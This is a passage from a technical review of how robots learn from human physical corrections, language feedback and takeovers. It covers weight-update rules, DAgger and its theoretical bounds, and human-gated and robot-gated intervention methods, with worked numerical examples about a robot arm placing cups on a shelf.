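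Losey and colleagues therefore tested a rule that changes one weight per correction. If a person means to change only one weight, an ideal push would alter the features as changing that weight would. Computing those changes takes too long during a run, so the researchers assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The rule then updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In the example, closeness changed by 0.3 and tilt by 0.1, so the weight on closeness rises to 0.5 and the weight on tilt stays at 0.5. The features need a common scale, because if the program measured tilt in degrees and closeness in metres, tilt would nearly always show the larger change.

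In simulation, a clumsy person who tended to pull the cup towards themselves had to correct the robot during an average of 3.56 time steps under this rule, compared with 5.24 when every weight changed at once. The two rules did equally well when the simulated person made perfect corrections.

Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. When the cup's angle and its height above the table both needed correcting, changing one weight at a time gave more accurate final weights. When only the height needed correcting, changing one weight at a time helped keep the already correct weight on the cup's angle from changing, but the robot learned the height less accurately. One possible reason is that a clumsy push can change the wrong feature most. If the operator's push had changed tilt by 0.3 and closeness by 0.1, the weight on tilt would have dropped to 0.2 and the weight on closeness would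 not have moved.

In both tasks, the rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. They did not push with significantly less force or for significantly less time.

Both rules treat each push as separate evidence. An operator might lift the arm and then move it forward in one manoeuvre, and neither correction alone shows what she wants. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method for learning from connected corrections together.

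### When the real reason is missing

The robot interprets every push using the features it has. Suppose the operator pulls the arm back because a colleague is standing beside the shelf, and the robot has no feature for distance to people. The pull also moves the cup farther from the shelf, so the update increases the penalty for being close to the shelf. The robot will then keep well clear of every shelf but may still swing a cup past someone's face at the table. Similar pushes will increase this mistaken penalty further.

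In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on a robot arm whose only adjustable feature was height above the table. When a person repeatedly pushed the arm to keep a mug upright, the robot treated the pushes as instructions about height, and its path began to oscillate.

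Their remedy is to estimate how well any available explanation fits the push. They multiply the cost in the model of the person by a number β. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at very high values the person acts perfectly according to the robot's cost function. Earlier methods fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it for each push:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, and u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. As before, λ is the weight on effort, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. If the person pushed hard to change something that none of the features measure, β is small.

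In a two-dimensional example with λ = 1, the robot measures only height. If the operator pushes up with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 1, the squared size of the push is 10. Pushing straight up would have had the same effect on height with a squared size of 9, so β = 1. If she pushes up with 3 and sideways with 4, the squared size is 25 and β is about 0.06. She probably meant the second push mainly as a sideways correction, which the robot has no feature to represent.

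To turn β into a decision, the researchers collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct. They therefore knew which pushes concerned a feature the robot had, and they could estimate the range of β for each kind. During a run, the program computes the probability p that the push concerned a known feature and shrinks the update accordingly:

θ = θ₀ − αpΔΦ

If p is 1, this is the original rule. If p is 0.1, the push that raised the weight on closeness from 0.2 to 0.5 now raises it only to 0.23.

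Twelve people provided the recorded pushes, and β was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature. Pushes made when the robot lacked the relevant feature still changed its existing features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned the wrong things from them.

In a second experiment, twelve people corrected the arm while it was learning. When the relevant feature was missing, the new method brought the executed path significantly closer to the desired one than the old rule did, and participants noticed less unintended learning. When the feature was present, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants gave both methods similar ratings for how well the robot did the task and understood what they wanted. This is unsurprising because a robot without the right feature can't learn the right behaviour under either method.

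A low β can mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that the person gave a clumsy push about a feature it already has. In a related test with full demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues found that a robot can also be confident when a feature is missing. They asked people to keep a cup away from their bodies, and some of the paths also happened to stay away from a laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the person, so it confidently concluded that people were avoiding the laptop. Adding features can make this worse, since a longer list is more likely to contain a wrong feature that happens to fit the demonstrations.

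Engineers also have to decide what the robot does when none of the explanations it can consider fits the push. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask for clarification when it shares a task with a person, or ignore the push and carry on when it is only assisting. Carrying on is a poor choice if the operator pushed the arm to protect a colleague, because the arm yields while she is holding it and then heads back towards the colleague.

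The method in Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* doesn't use a prepared list. It makes no assumptions about the task and learns from demonstrations, corrections, and preferences.

### Direction without distance

Even with the right features, a push can be too strong. Suppose the best path is 1 cm above the planned one and the operator lifts the arm by 3 cm. The bent path is 2 cm too high, which is worse than the planned path, but the update rule treats it as an improvement. Overshooting gets easier as the planned path gets closer to the best one.

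Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, use only the direction of the correction. Let a be the correction and ∇C the direction in which the cost rises fastest, measured at the current plan with the weights the person has in mind. The method assumes that

a·∇C < 0

A small step in the direction of the correction lowers the true cost. Half of all possible directions meet this condition, so the operator can be quite imprecise. The program also doesn't have to compute a bent path.

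Because the cost is a weighted sum, each correction gives a linear inequality for the weights, and the program discards the weights that violate it. The boundary passes exactly through the current guess, because the current plan is the best one for those weights and the cost therefore has zero slope at that plan. If the guess lies near the middle of the region of weights that remain possible, every correction removes a large part of that region.

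With a single weight between 0 and 1, the method halves the range of possible values after each correction. The first guess is 0.5. If the operator's correction means "more", the weight must be above 0.5, and the next guess is 0.75. If her next correction means "less", the weight lies between 0.5 and 0.75. After seven corrections, the remaining interval is narrower than 0.01, regardless of how hard she pushed.

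Jin and colleagues prove that the weights converge to the true ones if the corrections meet this assumption. They tested the method in simulations, in two games with human participants and on a real quadrotor. It succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections than methods that use the size of the push.

The drawback is that a wrong correction can permanently rule out the right weight. If the operator indicates "more" when the right weight is 0.4, the program discards everything below 0.5, including the right weight. Under the rule of Bajcsy and colleagues, she could correct the mistake by pushing the other way. Jin and colleagues allow for mistakes by averaging several corrections before each cut, so that only the average has to point the right way. Averaging removes random slips but does not help if the person makes the same mistake every time.

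### Learning the safety constraint itself

A planner can always accept more of one cost to reduce another. If the high path needs enough extra tilting, the planner will still send the cup past the edge of the shelf, whatever the weight on closeness. A constraint rules out such paths. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use directional corrections to learn a constraint in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*.

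MPC stands for model predictive control, in which the robot plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. In their method, the engineers supply the task cost J, and the robot learns the weights of a constraint:

g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + … ≤ 0

For the cup, the constraint could be θ − clearance ≤ 0, where θ is the clearance that the operator considers safe. To respect the constraint, the planner minimises

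J − γ ln(−g)

The logarithm makes the penalty grow without limit as the path approaches the boundary. A larger γ keeps the robot farther from it. Under mild conditions, this problem has a solution that strictly satisfies the constraint. But the planner uses the constraint as learned so far, which may not yet match what the operator considers safe.

The method guarantees that the robot will either learn an acceptable constraint within a limited number of corrections or report that no constraint of the chosen form matches what the person wants. As a simplified example, suppose the required clearance lies between 0 and 8 cm, and the operator would accept any value within a certain 1 cm range. Each correction halves the interval, so three corrections reduce it to 1 cm. A fourth would reduce it to 0.5 cm, which is too small to contain the operator's whole range, so one of the assumptions must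 be false.

Xie and colleagues assume that the corrections point towards safer motion, so their method attributes a contradiction to the form of the constraint. A careless operator could cause the same contradiction even when the features are good. The acceptable range must also have some width, because the halving could go on forever if only one exact value would satisfy the operator.

The method further assumes that the person makes each correction while the robot is still within the region she considers safe. The mathematics depends on this. The inequality for a correction a is

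a·(∇J + γ∇g/(−g)) < 0

Multiplying the inequality by −g makes it linear in the weights, so the program can make a flat cut. The inequality keeps its direction only if −g is positive under the operator's own constraint, meaning the robot has not yet crossed her boundary. Once the robot has crossed it, the cut could discard the right answer.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may cross the boundary while it is learning. The person then has to press an emergency stop and can restart the robot from a safe position. The guarantee limits the number of corrections but not the harm the robot could do between them, so safety during learning depends on an attentive person with a working stop button. A filter that enforces a known constraint cannot replace that person, because the robot is still learning the constraint.

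The researchers tested the method with users in two simulated games and on a real arm that poured water while moving. The robots learned the constraints from a few tens of corrections. That is a modest effort for a pouring task, but if the robot is carrying something dangerous, people would have to rely on the stop button for a long time while it learns.

### Corrections in words

Speech can supply the reason for a correction, which a push leaves out. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system from researchers at MIT and New York University that edits the list of features in response to a sentence. If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If not, it names a new feature, distance to the laptop, and writes the code that computes it. The system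 then looks for a broader intention behind the sentence and may widen the feature to all electronic devices. Finally, it removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl. The robot learns the weights separately, from demonstrations.

The researchers first tested FLEX on seven simulated navigation problems, scoring the best possible path 1 and the worst 0. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them from a long list scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once produced scores from 0.64 to 0.99.

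A simulated arm received five corrections in a row, and the objects on the table changed between corrections. FLEX found the right preferences after one or two corrections and kept them, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

Twelve people then watched a simulated arm and typed corrections in their own words. The arm was simulated because some of the comparison methods produced erratic motions that would have been unsafe on a real one. The researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended preferences. Nobody has yet used FLEX to correct a physical robot while the robot was running.

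FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, so it works for widely shared preferences but fails for unusual personal ones. It also does not use the user's words to adjust how much a feature matters. If the user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the robot already has the right feature but needs to give it a larger weight.

Removing features is also risky. If the operator says only "Keep clear of the shelf" and the language model classifies tilt as irrelevant, the cost function loses its penalty for tilting, and the planner may produce a path that carries a full cup at any angle. An operator who reads the edited feature list before the next run could spot the omission, but an error in a new feature's code may show up only once the arm moves.

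## Does training on corrected mistakes provably improve a robot?

Corrections to a neural network policy become training examples, in the hope that a network trained on enough of them will stop making the mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proved a version of this for DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Their proof relies on conditions that working robots rarely meet, and later research has found cases in which plain behaviour cloning works just as well.

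### DAgger step by step

DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action in any state, where a state is everything relevant about the robot and its surroundings at one moment.

1. Start with an empty data set.
2. Run the task. In the first round the expert usually controls the robot, and afterwards the latest policy does. The expert may still choose the action at a random share β of the steps, as long as β shrinks towards zero over the rounds.
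3. For every state the robot visited, record the action the expert would take there.
4. Add these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the whole data set and return to step 2.
6. After N rounds, test all the policies and keep the best one.

When the policy is in control, the expert only supplies labels. If the policy jams the cup against the raised shelf, it may keep pushing until the run ends, while the expert records at each moment that the arm should back off and lift.

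### A hundred steps with a 1% error

Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, so a completely failed run costs T. A cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Its cost on top of the expert's then has this limit:

extra cost ≤ T²ε

The policy makes about Tε mistakes per run. Because of covariate shift, each mistake may make it fail at every remaining step, of which there are at most T, so the extra cost can reach about T²ε. Ross and colleagues point out that in some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of the task's length.

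DAgger's bound uses the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches:

extra cost ≤ uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert controls the robot from then on. The proof compares runs in which the expert takes over from the policy after no steps, one step, two steps and so on. Each further step under the policy adds at most u, and only if the policy errs at that step. Over T steps, this adds up to at most uTε.

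With 100 steps, a 1% error rate and u = 1, the bounds on the average number of failed steps are 100 for cloning and 1 for DAgger, up to constants. The bound of 100 guarantees nothing, because the run has only 100 steps. The actual number may be lower. If the first mistake ruins that step and all later ones, the policy fails at 37 steps on average, compared with 1 if it always recovers immediately. For 200 steps, the averages are 114 and 2.

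The size of u depends on the task. If an expert needs five steps to free a jammed cup, u and the bound are both about 5. If the cup falls and breaks, no expert can undo the damage, so u may be close to 100 and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes recovery within a single step as "often a very strong requirement".

### Why one of the policies must be good

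An error rate of 1% is harder to reach under DAgger's bound, because the policy has to be accurate in the states it reaches, and those change whenever training changes the policy. Ross and colleagues handle this by treating the rounds as a repeated game. In each round the learner chooses a policy, and its loss is that policy's error rate in the states the policy reached. The learner's regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy, chosen afterwards using all the data.

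Training every new policy on all the data so far keeps the regret small. After 50 rounds, another round adds only about 2% to the data, so the best-fitting policy changes very little. For strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses, the regret shrinks towards zero with more rounds. If some policy can match all the collected labels with 1% error, the learner's average loss therefore approaches 1%. At least one of the learner's policies must then have done that well in the states it reached itself, and the bound uTε applies to that policy.

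The best policy need not be the latest one. The policy trained on today's corrections may be worse than yesterday's, so somebody has to test both. The proof also requires many rounds. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds grows with (uT)², which is around 10,000 for u = 1 and T = 100, up to constants. By comparison, TIDE learned its screwdriver task from 41 runs. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which deep networks generally don't have, so it doesn't apply to them directly.

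DAgger needed far fewer rounds in practice. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game, with one lap per round and a person supplying the steering labels. The cloned controller kept falling off the track no matter how many laps of demonstration it was trained on. After 15 rounds, DAgger's controller never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped from farther away. DAgger's controllers also got stuck at first, but training on the expert's labels from those moments let later controllers get free.

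Falling off the track in a game does no damage during training, but a robot can break things while it learns. The theorem limits only how badly one policy from the sequence performs on average, so it would still hold if the earlier policies had broken a cup in every run.

### How takeovers differ from DAgger's labels

An operator who takes over before the cup hits the shelf prevents damage, but she also changes what the robot can learn. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which studies learning from an automatic recovery controller, notes that such a system has labels only for the states in which the controller was in charge, whereas DAgger labels every state visited. Likewise, if the robot carries a cup at a slightly bad angle and the operator doesn't intervene, nobody records the better angle. Her inaction is still informative, since she apparently found the robot's action acceptable. *MILE* (Korkmaz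 and Bıyık, 2025) argues that takeover methods usually ignore this signal, and uses it by modeling when people intervene.

A takeover also prevents the robot from reaching the states its own actions would have led to. If the operator lifts the arm early every time, the cup never jams and the robot never learns to free it. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), long stretches of expert control may move the system far from the states the policy would reach, although methods in which the human decides when to take over tend to work well in experiments.

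DAgger lets the expert act sometimes, but its proof depends on this being rare. The proof limits how much the expert's actions can change which states the robot visits, and that limit is informative only if β, the chance that the expert acts at a given step, is below 1/T, or 1% in a task of 100 steps. In TIDE's screwdriver task, the human controlled 3.69% of the motion, in continuous stretches rather than at random steps. Switching at random would be closer to the theorem, but *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* notes that constant switching makes the system oscillate, which makes it hard for experts to give useful corrections.

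The theorem also assumes a fixed expert, whose action depends only on the current state. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, over about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how promising each state and action was.

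People tended to take over after the robot had stalled or lost progress for a while, even though its individual actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times. Their corrections scored lower than both the reference policy and human demonstrations. The corrections also often followed a different solution from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. A policy that copies both solutions may not consistently follow either one.

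These scores come from a learned reference, which could undervalue a sound human strategy that it rarely tried. The finding about poor corrections is therefore less certain than the one about timing. Late takeovers have also prompted new models of the operator. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models the operator with a threshold that can vary from moment to moment, and applies it to a stretch of the run.

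### Learning only from being stopped

In the most extreme case, the robot learns only that someone intervened. *RLIF* (2023) trains a policy to avoid interventions. In its main model of the human, the expert steps in with high probability, such as 95%, whenever the robot's action is worse than the expert's by more than a set margin. The takeovers Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded do not fit this model well, because the quality of the robot's current action hardly predicted them.

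*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyzes what such training can achieve when the person has only an emergency stop. If she stops the robot whenever it departs from the best action, only the best policy avoids all stops. If she stops it only when it is about to hit the shelf, many policies avoid all stops, including one that never picks up a cup. In the paper's simulated moon-landing task, the supervisor intervened when the craft descended too fast near the ground, and RLIF's policy learned to stay away from the ground.

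Their own method, RIFT, penalises both stops and departures from the policy the robot already had:

penalty = stops + ω · (difference from the old policy)

The constant ω sets how much weight the old policy gets. The old policy was at least directed toward landing, so the new one lands too. Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under this penalty leads to no more stops than the old one, and to fewer unless the old policy already had the minimum. The proof assumes that the program finds this best policy exactly and that the person's decision to stop depends only on the current state and action. It covers the number of stops, not cups placed, so if the old policy encoded little about the task, the new one may still fail without causing a stop.

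### When plain cloning is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the T² bound makes cloning look hopeless for long tasks partly because of how the analysis is done. As a simplified case, suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and the learner chooses one that matches 1,000 demonstrations perfectly. A candidate that departs from the expert in more than 1% of runs has less than a 0.005% chance of matching them all. The chance that any such candidate does so is under 5%, so the chosen policy very probably departs from the expert in at most 1% of runs. Even if every departure ruins all 100 steps of a run, departures ruin at most one step per run on average.

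This doesn't contradict the older bound. A policy that errs once in 1% of runs has an error rate of 0.01% per step, and T²ε is again 1. The new result is that the number of demonstrations needed to get there grows in proportion to T and not T². In general, the extra cost is at most about

R · log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible cost of a run, |Π| the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations. To get this guarantee, the training program has to minimise the log loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on this in general if one counts whole runs, unless there are further assumptions about the policies.

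The result from Foster and colleagues requires the expert to be deterministic, the expert's policy to be among the candidates, and the same policy to be used at every step. If the expert acts partly at random, as people do, quadratic growth can be unavoidable. The number of candidate policies also matters. For a network with three billion 16-bit parameters, log|Π| is about 33 billion, so the formula, taken literally, would require billions of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues expect that interaction helps in practice and that current assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

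Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, reached a different conclusion by counting labelled states instead of runs. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert for the right action there and updates the policy. If a label on request costs C times as much as one in a demonstration, STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u. With R = 100 and u = 1, R/u is 100, so a requested label can cost many times as much as a demonstrated one and still be worth it. With u = 50, R/u is only 2. On several of four simulated walking and running tasks, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

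Li and Zhang also prove that combining demonstrations with requested labels can take much less expert effort than using either alone. Their example resembles driving along a cliff edge with a safe slope beside it. A driver who makes a mistake on the slope gets trapped in a rest area. Demonstrations teach the robot to stay on the edge but never show how to leave the rest area. A robot that learns only by asking keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen enough of the edge. A robot that has demonstrations of the edge needs to ask only a few questions about the rest area.

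This supports the usual practice of starting with demonstrations and correcting later, but the proofs cover only discrete actions and a deterministic expert. They also assume that the expert labels single states, and Li and Zhang leave the expert effort required for takeover segments to future work. Their guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the versions trained, and few people would want to choose a policy that way for a robot carrying glasses.

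### Continuous movements

A "1% error per step" has a clear meaning when a robot chooses between left and right, but a much less clear one for an arm that can move to any height, where 30.01 cm instead of 30.00 cm already counts as a different action. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner can get very close to the expert's actions while practically never matching them exactly. In that case, theorems based on counting mismatches guarantee nothing.

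The result is worse if we measure the size of the errors instead. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which small disturbances die out by themselves and the expert acts smoothly, yet the cloned policy's error grows by a factor of at least 1.05 per step, up to a ceiling. A factor of 1.05 per step compounds to about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. This happens because the learner doesn't know exactly how the system responds to its commands. The demonstrations fit two different systems, and actions that steady one would destabilise the other.

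This applies to simple policies, which are smooth, have no memory and add the same randomness everywhere. More complex policies can avoid the exponential growth if the system is stable. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from such demonstrations can avoid it in the worst case. But cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) bases two remedies on these exceptions. The first, for stable systems, is to have the policy predict a short sequence of actions and carry it out without using new sensor readings in between. If the sequence is long enough, the total error stays within a constant factor of the training error, whatever the length of the task. An arm whose inner controller drives the gripper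 to each commanded position is typically stable in this sense. However, if a shelf moves during the sequence, the arm doesn't react until the sequence ends.

One approach for unstable systems is to slightly disturb the expert's commands in some demonstrations and record the commands the expert intended. The data then show how to recover from small errors, without repeatedly querying the expert. On a simulated humanoid, this worked better than DAgger, whose poor early policies led to less useful data.

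Both remedies keep the robot close to what the expert demonstrated, as long as the surroundings stay the same. Demonstrations with small disturbances around the old shelf height do not include placing a cup 4 cm higher, so correction is still useful when the surroundings change.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, prove what a robot can do in that situation without new labels. Their algorithm keeps all the policies that fit the original demonstrations, runs one of them, and stops as soon as any policy in a small set chosen from the others would act differently. Choosing this set requires recordings of the expert in the changed surroundings, but they need not include the expert's actions. With enough data, the robot rarely stops in the old surroundings, and in the new ones it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. The guarantee does not cover what happens after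 that, so it still holds if an arm freezes while holding a full cup above the shelf edge.

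## Who decides when the human takes control?

When Goel and colleagues' algorithm stops the robot, someone still has to put the cup on the shelf. Most systems give that job to a person. They differ in how they combine the person's commands with the robot's, and in whether the person or the robot decides when the person takes control.

### Switching and blending

In a switching system, either the person or the policy controls the arm at any moment. A blending system combines their commands, so the person adjusts a motion while the robot continues to carry it out.

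The simplest blend is a sum. Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2021), in *Corrective Shared Autonomy for Addressing Task Variability*, add the person's correction δy to the state xₙ that the robot had planned:

x = xₙ + δy

The state can include force as well as position, so an operator can make a polishing robot press harder without steering it. She makes corrections with a small three-axis device that works like a joystick. The program smooths her input, limits its size and reduces it further if it would make the tool collide with the surface. If she pushes against the direction of travel, the robot slows down or backs up along its path.

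Six people tried this on three tasks from aircraft manufacturing, with mistakes the researchers had planted, such as a 3 mm error in the position of two rivets. When rolling vinyl onto a curved surface, they gave input for 14.7 seconds on average, compared with 46.5 seconds when they steered the tool's position throughout. But the task took 118.6 seconds instead of 82.7, partly because the researchers had slowed the robot to give people time to spot problems. The robot did not learn from the corrections.

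Limiting the size of corrections can also block a necessary one. If the program allows corrections of up to 2 cm, the operator can't lift the cup over a shelf that is 4 cm higher. Hagenow and colleagues consider tightening the limit wherever the demonstrations agreed closely, but they point out that close agreement can give false confidence and that the user may then need an override.

*Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes ILSA, a system for people who steer an assistive arm with joysticks. ILSA uses a network to blend human and robot control. The network takes in the state of the task and the joystick command, and outputs a movement. If the directions of the command and the movement differ by less than 60° (a cosine above 0.5), the arm makes the network's movement. Otherwise the arm pauses briefly, and if the person keeps giving the same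 command, the arm follows that command.

An angle of 60° leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose the cup operator commands a movement straight up, and the network's movement is just under 60° from vertical, towards the shelf. By the time the network's movement has raised the cup 4 cm, it has also carried it almost 7 cm forward. If the cup started closer to the shelf than that, it hits the edge, even though the program treated the two commands as agreeing.

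ILSA updates its network after every use. In a study with 20 people who had never steered a robot, ten used it to fetch a cup of cereal from under a shelf that was missing from the training data. Their average time fell from 92.1 to 47.9 seconds within a few trials. By the fourth trial, they were significantly faster than a second group, which used a version that did not learn. In early trials, the arm could hit the shelf before the user steered it back down, so the pause did not reliably prevent collisions.

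Blending also makes the recordings harder to interpret, because each movement is partly the person's and partly the network's. DAgger and the methods derived from it switch control between the two instead, so every recorded action comes from one or the other.

### Human-gated DAgger

A switching system is human-gated if the person decides when to take over, and robot-gated if the robot decides when to hand over. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known human-gated method because the original DAgger is awkward for people to use. When a driver supplies labels while the policy drives, the driver's steering has no effect on the car. If DAgger instead chooses between driver and policy at random at each step, the wheel works only some of the time, which feels like a delay in the steering. People then overcorrect, and their labels get worse.

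HG-DAgger gives the expert uninterrupted control from the moment she takes over until she hands back. Its formal description uses a permitted set P, which contains all the states she considers safe. The gate g(x) is 0 if the state x is in P and 1 if it is not, and the command is

π(x) = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o)

where π_H is the human's action and π_N the policy's. Because g is always 0 or 1, one of the two terms disappears. The human responds to the full state x, while the policy receives only its sensor readings o. She may have heard that the fitter moved the shelf.

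Only the expert knows which states are permitted, so no program can keep the robot within them. Even if she reacts instantly, she takes over only after the robot has reached a state she considers unsafe.

HG-DAgger records labels only during takeovers. After each round, it adds them to the earlier data and trains the next policy. It also learns a warning threshold, τ. The policy is an ensemble of networks trained for the same task, and its "doubt" measures how much their outputs vary. The program logs the doubt at the start of every takeover and sets τ to the mean of the last quarter of the log. Kelly and colleagues leave out the earlier takeovers because the policies at that stage were less trained and less similar to the final one.

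If the log has eight entries and the last two are 0.4 and 0.2, τ is their mean, 0.3. A robot that handed over only when its doubt exceeded 0.3 would have missed the takeover at 0.2. Because τ is a mean, at least one of the averaged values will always fall below it unless they are all equal. A slow expert can also raise the threshold. If doubt rises as the car drifts into unfamiliar states, a late takeover adds a higher value to the log, and an automatic gate using that threshold would be late too. Kelly and colleagues used τ only to assess the finished policy and left automatic switching for future work.

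The researchers tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres, each in a random lane. All three methods started from 10,000 expert labels and added 2,000 in each of five further rounds, except that HG-DAgger collected fewer in the last round because its policy needed little help by then. In simulation, HG-DAgger's policies improved faster and more steadily than those from DAgger or behaviour cloning. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more often. The researchers suspect that the apparent steering delay spoiled the labels.

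The learned threshold separated safer states from riskier ones. The trained policy had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when it started from states with doubt below τ, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 per kilometre when it started from similar states with doubt above τ.

The researchers also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. Each policy's test covered roughly a kilometre.

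| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Collisions per km | Departures per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.97 | 5.84 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A policy that averages one collision per kilometre has a 37% chance of driving a given kilometre without one, so a count of zero does not show that HG-DAgger is safer than DAgger. Kelly and colleagues say the test was too short for firm conclusions. The simulation results are better evidence, though they come from only eight arrangements of obstacles.

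HG-DAgger relies entirely on the human expert for safety during training. According to a footnote in the paper, it should therefore not be used where she cannot quickly recognise and react to unsafe situations.

### Predicting disagreement

Human gating also requires the person to watch all the time. Alternatively, the robot can predict when it needs help. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) proposed SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the policy's action differs from the expert's by more than a threshold. At run time, this network does not need to query the expert. If it predicts a large difference, the expert takes over, and only those situations enter the training data. In a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert, SafeDAgger needed far fewer expert labels than DAgger and drove more laps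 without crashing.

A fixed threshold is a problem because the same error can be harmless in one place and serious in another. A 1 cm error hardly matters while the cup is in the middle of the room, but at the shelf it can make the cup hit the edge. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) criticise SafeDAgger for this in *EnsembleDAgger*. Their own rule lets the policy act only if its action is close to the expert's and the networks in its ensemble agree closely with one another. The first condition requires the expert's action at every step, or at least whenever the networks agree. That was easy to get in their simulations, but a human expert would have to keep steering while the policy was in control.

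Menda and colleagues say the second condition assumes that experts avoid dangerous states, so states missing from the demonstrations are probably closer to danger. The rule therefore treats familiar states as safe. This assumption fails when the task itself leads through a dangerous place. Every demonstration brings a cup within centimetres of the shelf edge, so the networks have plenty of training data for this region and their outputs agree there. If the shelf has moved up by 4 cm and the camera images look much the same as before, all the networks may output the old height. Because they agree, the rule doesn't hand control to the expert, and the cup hits the edge.

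### Novelty, risk and a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, address this problem by adding an estimate of risk. They call a narrow passage that leaves little room for error a bottleneck, and one of their examples is placing an object on a shelf without disturbing its neighbours. Their robot asks for help if a state is novel, measured by disagreement within an ensemble, or if it is risky. To estimate risk, the program learns a function Q that predicts how likely the current policy is to reach the goal:

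risk = 1 − Q

Q counts a later success for less than an earlier one, so a low Q can mean either that failure is likely or that success is many steps away. With a discount of 1% per step, a cup certain to reach the shelf in 100 steps has a Q of 0.37, while a cup that is about to arrive but has a 50% chance of falling has a Q of about 0.5. The program therefore rates the safer cup as riskier.

The operator sets a budget, which is the share of time steps at which she is willing to receive a request. With a budget of 1% and a record of 1,000 earlier states, the program sets the novelty threshold so that ten of those states exceed it, and sets the risk threshold the same way. Up to 20 states may therefore trigger a request. Engineers don't have to tune the thresholds by hand, but this method ranks states against one another instead of measuring danger. It flags the riskiest 1% of states even when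 the policy is excellent, and a poor policy may need help far more often than that.

Handing control back takes more than a drop below the same threshold. The robot's action must be close to the human's, and the risk must be below the median of earlier states. The gap between the two risk thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth. It also reduces the operator's burden, which Hoque and colleagues define as

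burden = number of takeovers × (time lost in switching + length of a takeover)

If switching adds 20 steps to each takeover, four takeovers of 30 steps each total 200 steps. Two takeovers of 60 steps each total 160, with the same amount of steering.

In the ThriftyDAgger user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots performed 80% better than with the next-best method, and the people did 58% better at their own task. This is direct evidence that the timing of requests affects the person as well as the robot, though the robots were simulated and mistakes had no real consequences.

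### When the expert changes her strategy

None of these gates can detect that the operator has changed her mind, because only her actions can reveal it. If she now wants the cups at the other end of the shelf, the room looks exactly as it did before, so the robot's networks still agree with one another and predict success at the old task.

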